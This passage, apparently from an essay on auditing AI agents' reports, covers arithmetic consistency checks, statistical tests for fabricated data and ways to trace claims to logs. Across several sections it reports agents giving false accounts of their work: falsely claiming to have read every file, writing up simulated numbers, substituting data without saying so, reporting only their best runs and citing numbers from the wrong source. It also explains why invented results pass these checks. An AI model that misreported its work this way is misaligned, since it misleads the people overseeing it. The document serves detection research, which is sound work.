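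Some impossible combinations are easy to spot. Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two classes, so it must lie between them. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 95% accuracy with success rates of 90% and 92%, which can't be right. Others are hard to spot without the program. With 50 items in one class and 150 in the other, success rates of 84% and 94% mean 42 and 141 correct answers, so the accuracy must be 183 out of 200, or 91.5%. A reported accuracy of 91.33% is therefore impossible, though it would look reasonable to most readers.

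Fazekas and Kovács have applied their method to published machine-learning research, including 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. The researchers in those papers used the same test images, but some counted every pixel and others counted only those inside the circular area that the camera captures. About 30% of the scores were impossible under either way of counting. Most of the rest were possible under only one, so many papers contained rankings based on scores that weren't comparable.

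The check can also point to a particular mistake. A paper on predicting premature birth used 300 recordings, 38 of them from premature births, and reported an accuracy of 94.47%. The researchers had divided the recordings into five groups and tested their method on each group in turn. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of dividing the recordings and found that none could give the reported scores. The scores would be possible if the test data had included artificial copies of the recordings from premature births, bringing their number to 244. Other researchers had already concluded that this mistake had probably caused unrealistically good results in 11 papers, but they had rebuilt all 11 methods to find it.

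That evidence comes from papers written by people, so using the method to audit agents is still a proposal. It should transfer well, since agents report the same kinds of scores. An auditor who supplied the test set also knows how many items it contains, whereas readers of published papers often have to guess.

### Totals and running times

Another proposed check for agents is to add up the parts of a total. If an agent reports that it reviewed 221 files and found no problems in 180, minor problems in 29 and serious problems in eight, it has accounted for only 217, and the auditor can ask about the other four. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) applied a related check to published results, reconstructing the table of correct and incorrect answers behind each result and testing whether it matched the stated make-up of the data.

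The second proposal is to test whether the agent had enough time to do the work it reported. Suppose an agent reports that it trained ten models with 100 passes through the data each, that a pass took 90 seconds, and that the whole experiment took two hours. Training the ten models one after another would take 25 hours. Even if the agent trained all ten at once, each would take two and a half hours, so the three claims can't all be true.

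This check is clear-cut only because the example gives the time per pass. Without it, the auditor would have to estimate how fast the work could have gone and judge whether the reported time is plausible. An honest agent may have finished early because it reused saved results or stopped training once a model no longer improved. A surprisingly short time is a good reason to look at the logs, but it is weaker evidence than an impossible percentage.

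### Why honest reports fail

An impossible number proves that something is wrong with the number or with the auditor's assumptions about it. In the articles whose data Brown and Heathers obtained, they traced errors to misreported sample sizes, missing answers, copying mistakes and a spreadsheet formula that selected the wrong cells. An agent's report can fail for similar reasons. Each of these scores is impossible for a single run on 40 items, but each could come from a real test:

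| Reported accuracy | What could have happened |
|---|---|
| 83.8% | Three items timed out and the agent left them out: 31 of 37 correct |
| 83.7% | The agent averaged two runs and cut off the last digit: 67 of 80 correct, or 83.75% |
| 85.2% | The agent swapped two digits of 82.5%: 33 of 40 correct |

If an agent leaves out three items without saying so, its report is incomplete, so the failed check is still useful. But the agent did run the test, so an auditor would be wrong to call the result fabricated.

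Hidden averaging has already caused a public dispute over GRIM. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a critic who found impossible averages in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The critic assumed that each participant gave one rating. The original researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. An auditor would make the same mistake by testing an average over several runs as if it came from a single run. The commentary recommends reporting every failure conditionally, as inconsistent if the data were whole numbers and the stated sample size is correct.

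Averages over groups of different sizes cause a similar problem. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with five groups of test items, averaged the groups' scores, and tested the averages as if they came from one large group. The software wrongly found them inconsistent. Baygin and colleagues recommend a separate verdict of "not assessable" for cases where the auditor doesn't know enough about the experiment. These cases are common. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* found too little information to check 823 of 2,456 results.

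Auditors can avoid many false alarms by asking agents to report counts, such as "33 of 40", and to explain any missing items. However, this makes invented results harder to detect, because an invented count always produces a possible percentage.

### Why false reports pass

The most direct test of whether these checks detect fraud gave discouraging results. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar control papers. Only 103 of the 436 papers had averages that GRIM could test.

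| Problem | Retracted papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Pairs of average and standard deviation that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Statistical tests with a minor p-value error (statcheck) | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Statistical tests with an error that changed the conclusion (statcheck) | 0.9% | 1.8% |

GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the retracted papers from the others, and statcheck found fewer errors in the retracted ones. If half of all averages came from fraudulent papers, an average that failed GRIM would have only about a 57% chance of coming from one. Crone suggests that people who fabricate data may take extra care to report their statistics correctly.

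The GRIM and GRIMMER results are less certain than they appear in the table, because many papers didn't state how many people were in each group. Crone estimated the missing group sizes by dividing the total evenly, and a wrong estimate can make a correct average fail or an impossible one pass. Still, there is good reason to expect a weak result, because GRIM can catch someone who invents an average but not someone who invents the individual answers and calculates the average with ordinary software, which will always give a possible one.

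Agents can produce false results in the same way. The agent that Chen and colleagues tested wrote up simulated numbers. If a program simulates 40 answers and counts 33 as correct, the agent will report 82.5%, which passes the check even though no real test took place. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) argues more broadly that GRIM and statcheck are powerful when their assumptions hold, but were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

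Real numbers in the wrong place are also hard to catch. In the sample of agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. Such numbers come from real calculations, so they usually pass arithmetic checks. GRIM might catch one if the two experiments differed in size. For example, 43 correct answers out of 50 give 86.0%, which is impossible on a 40-item test. If both tests had 40 items, GRIM would not detect the error.

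Many results can't be tested with GRIM because they don't come from counts. A running time or a model's training loss, for example, can take almost any value. A few such measures limit each other. For a set of predictions, the root mean square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error. But an auditor can't check this if the agent reports only one of them.

The same is true of most claims about what an agent did. "I reviewed every file" contains no number, and adding one may not help. When Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read all 221 files, the set did contain 221 files.

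## The case for looking for statistical signatures of invention

Real measurements vary by chance. Two groups of patients differ slightly in average age, and so do a program's running times from one run to the next. Someone who invents results has to imitate this variation, and people are bad at judging chance. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, explains that most statistical tests for fabrication rely on this weakness. Invented data may vary too little, favour certain digits, or lack the links between variables that real data have. In tests of reaction time, for example, people with slower averages also tend to vary more, and a fabricator may not know this.

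The best argument for these tests is that they can catch invented numbers that pass every arithmetic check. Forty invented answers with a correctly calculated average may still look unlike anything 40 real people would give. But the evidence is only probabilistic. Honest experiments will occasionally produce strange patterns, and will often seem to if the auditor is wrong about what honest data look like.

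### Last digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise. If a program takes 48.317 seconds, nothing about the program makes a final 7 more likely than a final 2, so over many measurements each digit should appear about equally often. A chi-square test measures how far the digits depart from this:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E

Here O is the number of times a digit appears, E is the number of times it is expected to appear, and Σ means adding over all ten digits. If an agent reports 100 running times, E is 10.

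| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it appears | 2 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 13 | 4 |
| (O − E)² ÷ E | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The bottom row adds up to 24.4. Random digits would give a total above 16.9 only 5% of the time and above 24.4 about 0.4% of the time, so these running times deserve a closer look. Most of the total comes from the twenty 7s and the shortage of 0s.

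The last-digit test needs a lot of numbers. Hartgerink gives 50 as the minimum, but even that may be too few to detect a strong preference for one digit. If an agent ended its invented numbers with 7 twice as often as it should and used the other digits equally, the test would catch it about 31% of the time with 50 numbers and about 62% of the time with 100.

The test also needs numbers whose last digit is free to vary, which rules out many accuracy scores. On a test with 500 items, each correct answer adds 0.2 points, so every score with one decimal place ends in an even digit. A hundred honest scores would have a chi-square of about 100 or more, and would be wrongly flagged as invented. Running times and training losses are better candidates if the agent reports enough decimals.

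### Standard deviations that are too alike

A fabricator may remember to vary the averages but forget that standard deviations also vary by chance. If several groups come from the same population, with n people in each, a group's standard deviation will typically miss the true value σ by about σ ÷ √(2n). The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn developed a test for standard deviations that are closer together than this. It has four steps:

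1. Combine the groups' variances s² into one estimate, giving larger groups more weight: MS = Σ(n − 1)s² ÷ Σ(n − 1).
2. Divide each group's variance by MS, so that the results average about 1.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of those results, which measures how much the groups differ.
4. Simulate many sets of groups with the same sizes and equal true variances, and count how often they differ as little as the reported ones.

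The simulation generates each group's variance by drawing a value from a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and dividing it by n − 1. This assumes that the underlying data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Simonsohn applied the test to work by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters. In one study, three groups of 15 people had standard deviations of 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65. The formula above gives a typical error of about 4.6 for groups of that size, but these three values had a standard deviation of only 0.54. Only 1.21% of 100,000 simulated sets were as similar. According to Crone and Green (2025) in *Tools of the data detective*, Smeesters resigned after an investigation, having admitted to leaving out data to get significant results and told the committee that the original data no longer existed.

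A result of 1.21% is not overwhelming evidence, since about one honest study in 80 would look as suspicious. The test is more persuasive when the same pattern recurs in several studies by one person or several reports by one agent.

### Too many large p-values

In a randomised trial, chance alone decides which patients get the treatment. Any difference between the groups at the start, such as in age or weight, is therefore due to chance, and the p-values for these baseline differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with only about one in ten above 0.9. Someone who invents a trial wants the groups to look comparable and may make them nearly identical, which produces too many p-values close to 1.

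The reversed Fisher test looks for this pattern. It takes all the p-values above a threshold t, usually 0.05, and calculates

χ² = −2 × Σ ln(1 − (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)).

For k p-values, the auditor compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.3 to the total, while one of 0.997 adds 11.5. Hartgerink illustrates the test with ten simulated trials and ten invented ones. The simulated trials had p-values from 0.25 to 0.88 and a total of 18.4, well below the 5% threshold of 31.4. The invented trials had nearly identical averages in both groups, so every p-value was at least 0.994 and the total was 118.0.

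A similar analysis exposed one of the largest frauds in medicine. In 2000, Kranke, Apfel and Roewer raised doubts about the data of the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, but a reviewer thought the three were on a "crusade", and no investigation followed. Twelve years later, another anaesthetist, John Carlisle, examined the baseline data in 168 of Fujii's trials and found far too many large p-values. That led to an investigation, and journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. Hartgerink later applied the reversed Fisher test to just five of the comparisons, on fentanyl doses, and got a probability of 3.6%.

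The Fujii case shows what the method can do with a large body of work by someone already under suspicion. It is less clear how well the method works as a general screen. Carlisle later applied it to 5,087 trials, and according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted ones. Nobody knows how many of these are fraudulent. Honest trials can also have too many large p-values, for instance if researchers ran one-sided tests in the wrong direction.

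### Paying psychologists to invent data

Known cases of fraud are a poor way to judge a test for fabricated data, because they include only those that were caught. Hartgerink and three colleagues therefore paid researchers to fabricate data, then checked whether statistical tests could distinguish it from real data. They first released this work as *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019).

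The first study used the anchoring effect, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Thirty-nine psychologists each invented averages and standard deviations for four anchoring experiments. Their numbers had to show an effect of the anchor but no effect of the participants' sex, and a spreadsheet showed them whether they had succeeded. They received $30, plus $50 if their data were among the three sets hardest to detect, and they knew that the researchers would use statistical tests. The researchers compared the invented data with 36 genuine datasets from Many Labs, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated the same experiments.

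In the second study, 28 researchers invented data for individual participants in a Stroop experiment, where people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Each researcher supplied an average reaction time and a standard deviation for each of 25 people in two conditions. Each earned €100, with another €100 for the three best fabricators. The genuine datasets, 21 this time, came from a later Many Labs project.

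The table gives each method's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One method tests first digits against Benford's law, which predicts that numbers of widely varying size start with 1 far more often than with 9.

| Method | Anchoring (summary figures) | Stroop (individual data) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Variance test, similar groups only, all experiments | 0.76 or 0.83 | 1.00 |
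| Variance test, one experiment or condition at a time | 0.37 to 0.80 | – |
| Variance test, all groups treated alike | 0.26 or 0.54 | – |
| Reversed Fisher test | 0.50 and 0.52 | – |
| Links between averages and standard deviations | – | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| First digits (Benford's law) | – | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Several tests combined | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.96 |

Where the table gives two figures for the variance test, the first comes from the standard deviation of the groups' variances and the second from their range.

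The digit tests and the reversed Fisher test, which were used in the most famous cases, did no better than chance. The psychologists produced ordinary last digits. They also didn't make their non-significant p-values too large, perhaps because the spreadsheet showed them the p-values as they worked. In the Stroop study, the Benford test was usually worse than guessing, because the invented averages fit Benford's law better than the real ones.

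The simplest and most useful sign was that the psychologists exaggerated the effect they had to produce. In the anchoring study, the typical invented effect was a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.66 in the real data. In the Stroop study, only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the real ones.

The variance test did well only after a correction. Hartgerink and colleagues had planned to analyse all the groups together, but the four experiments measured such different things, from miles to numbers of babies, that there was no reason to expect similar variances. One version of this planned test flagged all 39 invented datasets and all 36 genuine ones. After seeing the results, they thought of a better version, which compared only groups of the same kind. At a strict 1% cut-off, it flagged nine of the invented datasets and none of the genuine ones. With so few genuine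 datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

In the Stroop study, the invented datasets all ranked as more suspicious than the real ones, but the real ones also failed at the usual 5% cut-off, so an auditor with no real data for comparison would have accused everyone. The researchers therefore recommend always comparing suspect data with real data on the same question, and they argue against automatic screening.

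### How language models invent numbers

When asked for one random number at a time, a language model favors certain numbers far more strongly than any person does. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number 200 times. It gave 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

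Other models choose different numbers most often. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) describes an earlier study by Coronado-Blázquez, which made 75,600 requests to six models and found that the most common choices from 1 to 100 were 37, 47 and 73. The paper also compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. All 15 spread their choices less evenly after tuning.

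However, an agent that invents a table of results writes the numbers together, and models match a distribution much better that way than when they give one number at a time. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a whole list in one reply, on simple tasks with a few possible answers, the results came close to the requested distribution. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, set a harder test, asking 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions. The median model passed for only one distribution when it wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, and ten of the models passed for none when asked for one number per request.

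Auditors may find invented lists harder to catch than this result suggests, because a statistical test on 1,000 numbers picks up very small errors, and an agent's report may have only 30 numbers. GPT-4o also passed for all three of the simplest distributions when it wrote the numbers together, including the bell curve, which an agent would probably imitate to fake measurement noise.

Too little variation may be a more reliable sign than favourite digits. Zhao and colleagues gave six models a target average height of 169 cm and a target standard deviation of 10 cm, then asked them to write 1,000 separate descriptions of people. The average heights were within about 4 cm of the target, but the standard deviations were only 0.9 to 5.6 cm.

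Models can also miss the links between variables. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o produced records for 6,166 fictional surgical patients. The researchers judged the averages and ranges plausible, and each patient's body mass index matched their height and weight. But the published ranges suggest that height and weight were unrelated. Heights ran from 150 to 199 cm, weights from 45 to 149 kg, and body mass index from 11.4 to 66.2. The lowest index requires a patient of 199 cm who weighs 45 kg, and the highest requires one of 150 cm who weighs 149 kg. Taller patients tend to weigh more, so such combinations would be very rare in real data.

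The average age in that dataset (53.5, in a range of 18 to 89) and the average height (174.5 cm) were also both exactly in the middle of their ranges. A program that picked every value in a range equally often would produce averages like these. Real ages and heights cluster, so an auditor could see the difference at once by comparing the data with a real hospital dataset.

For tables of results, the best evidence comes from *TAB-AUDIT*, which compared research papers by people with papers that a model had invented without running any experiments. The invented tables repeated values more often, had more columns that rose or fell steadily, and gave numbers to fewer decimal places. A classifier trained on such features caught 93% of the papers invented by GPT-4o, with false alarms on about 5% of the human ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 22% of the papers invented by the newer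 GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 had invented one paper in ten, about 31% of the papers the classifier flagged would be invented.

Another problem with using this classifier on agents is that it learned to separate human papers from invented ones, but an agent writes its report whether or not it ran the experiment. Some of the differences may come from how models lay out tables. A version that used only the layout, such as the number of rows and columns, had an AUROC of 0.96, slightly better than the 0.95 of a version that used only patterns in the digits and decimals. To show that the method detects invention, someone would have to test it on real and invented results written up by the same agent.

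Agents can also easily avoid bad digits by running code. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that sufficiently powerful models can produce good random numbers with tools, or even by working through the steps of a random number generator. The psychologists could use random number generators too. In the anchoring study, detection based on effect sizes was much less reliable for the 11 who did than for the others, with an average AUROC of 0.60 against 0.80. In the Stroop study, using a generator made no consistent difference.

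Code that invents data can leave a statistical signature. Programmers often give a random number generator a fixed starting value, called a seed, so that they can repeat a run exactly. If an agent fakes several experiments with the same script and seed, the supposedly independent noise may be identical in all of them. An auditor would need the individual data points to notice this, since averages and rounding could hide it.

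### Why Benford's law doesn't suit accuracy scores

Benford's law gives the share of numbers that should start with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers in a dataset should start with 1 and 4.6% with 9. The law works for data such as town populations, which range from a few hundred to many millions. Crone and Green note that the values should ideally run from 1 to 100,000, without a cut-off or heavy rounding, and that a good test needs at least 250 of them.

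Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the models in a typical comparison may all score between 70% and 99%. Those scores all start with 7, 8 or 9, whereas Benford's law predicts that only 15.5% should. A table of real results would fail a Benford test by a wide margin. The reaction times in the Stroop study had the same problem, since hardly anyone responds in under 50 milliseconds or over 2,000, and the test flagged the averages in all 21 genuine datasets.

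File sizes and word counts may suit Benford's law better, since they can range from a few to millions. But file sizes invented by a language model might also follow the law and pass the test. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that small first digits were more common in a large collection of training text, as the law predicts. When models made numerical mistakes, their first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

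### Repeated runs that agree too well

The variance test looks well suited to agents because they often report several runs of the same experiment. Suppose an agent tests a model five times on 500 questions, and the scores are all close to 80%. An auditor might calculate how much they should vary as follows:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

This is the standard deviation we would expect if each run used a new random sample of 500 questions. But agents usually run the same 500 questions each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates two sources of variation in a score, the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers to a given question. A fixed test set removes the variation from the choice of questions, because a hard question is just as hard in every run.

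Suppose the model always gets 380 of the questions right, always gets 80 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is still 80%, but only those 40 questions can change the score between runs. The standard deviation between runs is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 questions, or 0.6 percentage points, about a third of what the auditor expected.

An honest agent would then look like a fabricator. If five runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the auditor would conclude that real scores agree this closely only about 2.6% of the time. For ten runs with the same standard deviation, the figure would be about 0.1%, so an agent that did more work would look more suspicious. If the model always gave the same answers, it would be normal for every run to have exactly the same score.

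The same mistake would also let an agent pass if it invented five scores with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, even though real runs of this model would vary much less.

To avoid both errors, the auditor needs the model's answer to each question in each run, not just a table of final scores. The auditor can then see which answers changed between runs and use them to calculate how much the total score should vary.

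## The case for tracing every claim to a record

In December 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green of door-to-door canvassing in Los Angeles. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people for more than a year. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and wanted to extend it. When they examined its data in early 2015, they noticed that voters' answers changed surprisingly little between surveys, but they set their doubts aside.

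*Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes a pilot study, launched in May, whose response rate was notably lower than the one LaCour and Green had reported. Hoping to copy the original methods, the researchers contacted the survey firm that they believed had done the work. The firm said that it didn't know of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and lacked the means to carry out many of the recruitment procedures in LaCour and Green's paper.

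Broockman and Kalla went back to the data that same day. By the next day, they had found that the voters' starting answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey that LaCour had access to. Adding random noise to that survey produced data just like the later rounds. Three days later, Green asked *Science* to retract the paper.

The journal's notice, McNutt's *Editorial retraction* (2015), gives several reasons, including reported cash payments to participants that LaCour's attorney said nobody had made. LaCour did not agree to the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015). He couldn't supply the raw data, which he said he had destroyed under university policy. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* points out that the policy required researchers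 to destroy only the information that identified participants.

The firm's answer was stronger evidence than the data file because LaCour had supplied the file himself, and he had no control over what the firm would say about its own staff and projects. The answer also directly addressed whether the survey had happened. An odd pattern in the data may have an innocent cause, and Broockman and colleagues stress that none of the eight irregularities they found would be definitive alone.

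The firm's denial wasn't conclusive either, since Broockman and Kalla might have contacted the wrong firm, so they needed the data to make their case. Broockman said "The hero here is open data" in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). But he and Kalla had been looking at that data for months, and they pursued their doubts only after the firm said it knew nothing of the work.

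For agents, the lesson is to believe a claim only if a record shows the action that produced it. This would be too strict for most human research, because few scientists keep a log of everything they do. But a harness can log every tool call as it happens. Because the model that writes the report doesn't write the log, the harness can serve the same purpose as the survey firm, as long as the agent can't alter the log.

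### How much logs and code help

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how much an auditor gains from such records. The researchers studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. For each of four kinds of bad practice, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it. Where the systems rarely or never committed the bad practice themselves, the researchers planted it by editing the code and logs.

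They then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each project had the fault. In one condition the model saw only the paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and the code.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests that are too easy | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into the training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
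| Choosing a flattering measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is close to chance, but with the logs and code as well it was right 74% of the time. It improved most at detecting test data that had leaked into training, which an auditor can see in the code but seldom in the paper.

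A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. If one project in ten had a fault, about 22% of the flagged projects would have one. The planted faults may also have been easier to find than natural ones, because the researchers had edited the logs to match. So the study is good evidence that records help, but not that a model can audit them reliably.

The records also showed changes that the papers had left out. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems test data with 20% or 30% of the answers deliberately made wrong, so a method tested on that data could score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used a smaller sample of the data or created its own data, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

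In those four runs, an auditor could have seen from the scores alone that something was wrong. But in one run, Agent Laboratory also tested its method on data it had made up, and the method scored 66%, which wasn't suspicious because it was below the 70% limit. The paper didn't mention the substitution, so an auditor would have needed the logs to find it.

Selective reporting is harder to trace, because every number in the paper may be genuine. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results in training had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment when the scores were in their original order, but chose it 49% of the time after the reversal. A reader of the resulting paper would see a real score but not the four results the system passed over. To detect this, an auditor also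 has to trace in the other direction, from the records of every run to the paper.

### Why finding the number proves little

The obvious way to trace a reported number is to search the agent's files for it. The trouble is that an invented number will often be there by chance. Suppose the files hold 2,000 values, spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rounded to three decimals. An invented three-decimal value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any one of them, so the chance that it matches at least one is

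1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.86.

The search would therefore find a match for about 86% of invented numbers. If the agent invented ten numbers, all ten would have matches about 23% of the time. Reporting a fourth decimal lowers the chance of a match for a single number from 86% to 18%, but the chance returns to 86% if the files hold 20,000 values. Real results also cluster, so if most of the accuracy scores in the files lie between 0.85 and 0.95, an agent that invents a plausible accuracy is even more likely to match one of them.

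Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured the problem in the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. They slightly changed the last digits of numbers in the papers so that the new values were wrong. A search still found 88% of these wrong values somewhere in the agent's files.

Annotators also labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They traced 158 to the right result, found 47 only in the wrong place, and couldn't find six at all. The other 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. A search for the value alone accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

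Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from the wrong source. That share falls to 81% after the researchers correct for deliberately including extra numbers that were easy to trace. They conclude that agents usually misattribute real numbers and seldom invent them.

The chance matches weaken that conclusion. If an agent had invented a number, the annotators would usually have found the same value somewhere in the files and labelled it as coming from the wrong source. At a match rate of 88%, 53 invented numbers would get about 47 such labels, which is how many the annotators assigned. The locations of the matches are better evidence of misattribution.

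| What the paper reported | Where the number occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| 0.9992 as the proposed method's fidelity (closeness to a target) | The fidelity of the baseline method, 0.99920 |
| 0.144 as the error of a control that used raw input | The error of a version that used a learned encoder, 0.1437 |
| 0.045 as the relative error of the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run, 0.0453 |
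| 1.57 as a multiplier for the extra quantum operations needed | The time taken by one step, 1.57 seconds |

The first two look like real results that the agent copied from the wrong row or file. The last could easily be an invented number that happened to match a timer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few such matches with unrelated lines, so misattribution is probably common, but the split between misattributed and invented numbers remains uncertain.

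### Matching a number to its experiment

To establish where a number came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around it in the paper with the words that label it in the files. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model:

1. Collect the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, this means the row label, column heading and caption.
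2. Collect the numbers in the agent's data files and logs, along with their labels. Leave out the agent's code, notes and drafts, because writing a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. For each number in the paper, find the entries in the files that round to it, and score how well their labels match the surrounding text.
4. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
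5. Certify the number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The score for a match is

s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where C is the set of informative words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that label the entry. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in either. Suppose the sentence has 16 informative words and the label has six. If they share four, the score is 4 ÷ (√18 × √16) = 0.24, which is high enough. If they share only one, it is 1 ÷ (√21 × √16) = 0.05, and the checker won't certify the number.

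The decoys guard against accidental matches. In a large table of similar results with similar labels, even a wrong value may match an entry whose label fits. If the decoys score as well as the reported number, the match is weak evidence that the number is right.

With the decoys, the checker certified 1.3% of a set of values known to be wrong, whereas it would have certified 18.9% without them. The decoys did not improve precision on the numbers that people had labelled, because few of the errors there were of the type that decoys catch. Most of the improvement on those numbers came from comparing words.

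Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, the annotators had traced 78 to the right result, a precision of 92%. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be between 84% and 97%. The researchers set the rules before anyone labelled a number, so they couldn't have tuned the rules to fit the labels. But the labels are not perfect. When one annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 15 stayed the same and the other five all moved towards "wrong source".

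The checker's main weakness is that it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper. The rest need some other check, because an uncertified number may still be true. The checker also ignores whole numbers, so it cannot test many claims about what the agent did. In the same set of papers, a model judge found false claims that the checker would not have tested. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when there had been nine.

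### Comparing the checker with a language model

A language model can read a sentence more flexibly than a program that counts shared words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide, passage from the paper and three best matches from the files that the annotators had. They compared the methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Share of traceable numbers accepted |
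|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value alone | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both checker and Claude | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Claude had the same precision as the checker and accepted far more traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the whole study, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 came from the wrong source, which is the error the auditor most needs to catch.

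Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend running the checker first, then having a model sort the remaining numbers for human review. An auditor who wanted to skip human review could accept only the numbers that pass both the checker and the model. In this sample, that would have let through only one unsupported number.

The researchers also ran the checker on as many of the 135 submissions as they could. It finished 99 that contained numbers to check, a total of 14,577 numbers. Most of the others had result files too large for the available time or storage, so even a complete record can be impractical to search.

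On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6-Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6-sol, but only between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, even though 99% of its numbers appeared somewhere in its files and the benchmark's own judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-sol's.

One possible explanation is that the judge checked each paper against only two or three questions about traceable numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results correctly and been less careful with the rest. But when the researchers read 14 of its uncertified numbers, some were traceable values in sentences containing many numbers, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. The low figure shows that its papers are hard to audit, but it doesn't show that most of their numbers are wrong.

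Agents could make claims much easier to trace by having a program copy each value from the results file into the paper. The program would then be a record of where each value came from, and agents would be less likely to copy the wrong row.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

Much of what an agent reports is not a number in a results file but an action, such as searching a mailbox or opening a web page. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the harness issue a signed receipt for every tool call. If a user asks an agent to find emails from Alice, the process works as follows:

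1. The model requests a search of the mailbox.
2. The harness runs the search. The model has no part in this step.
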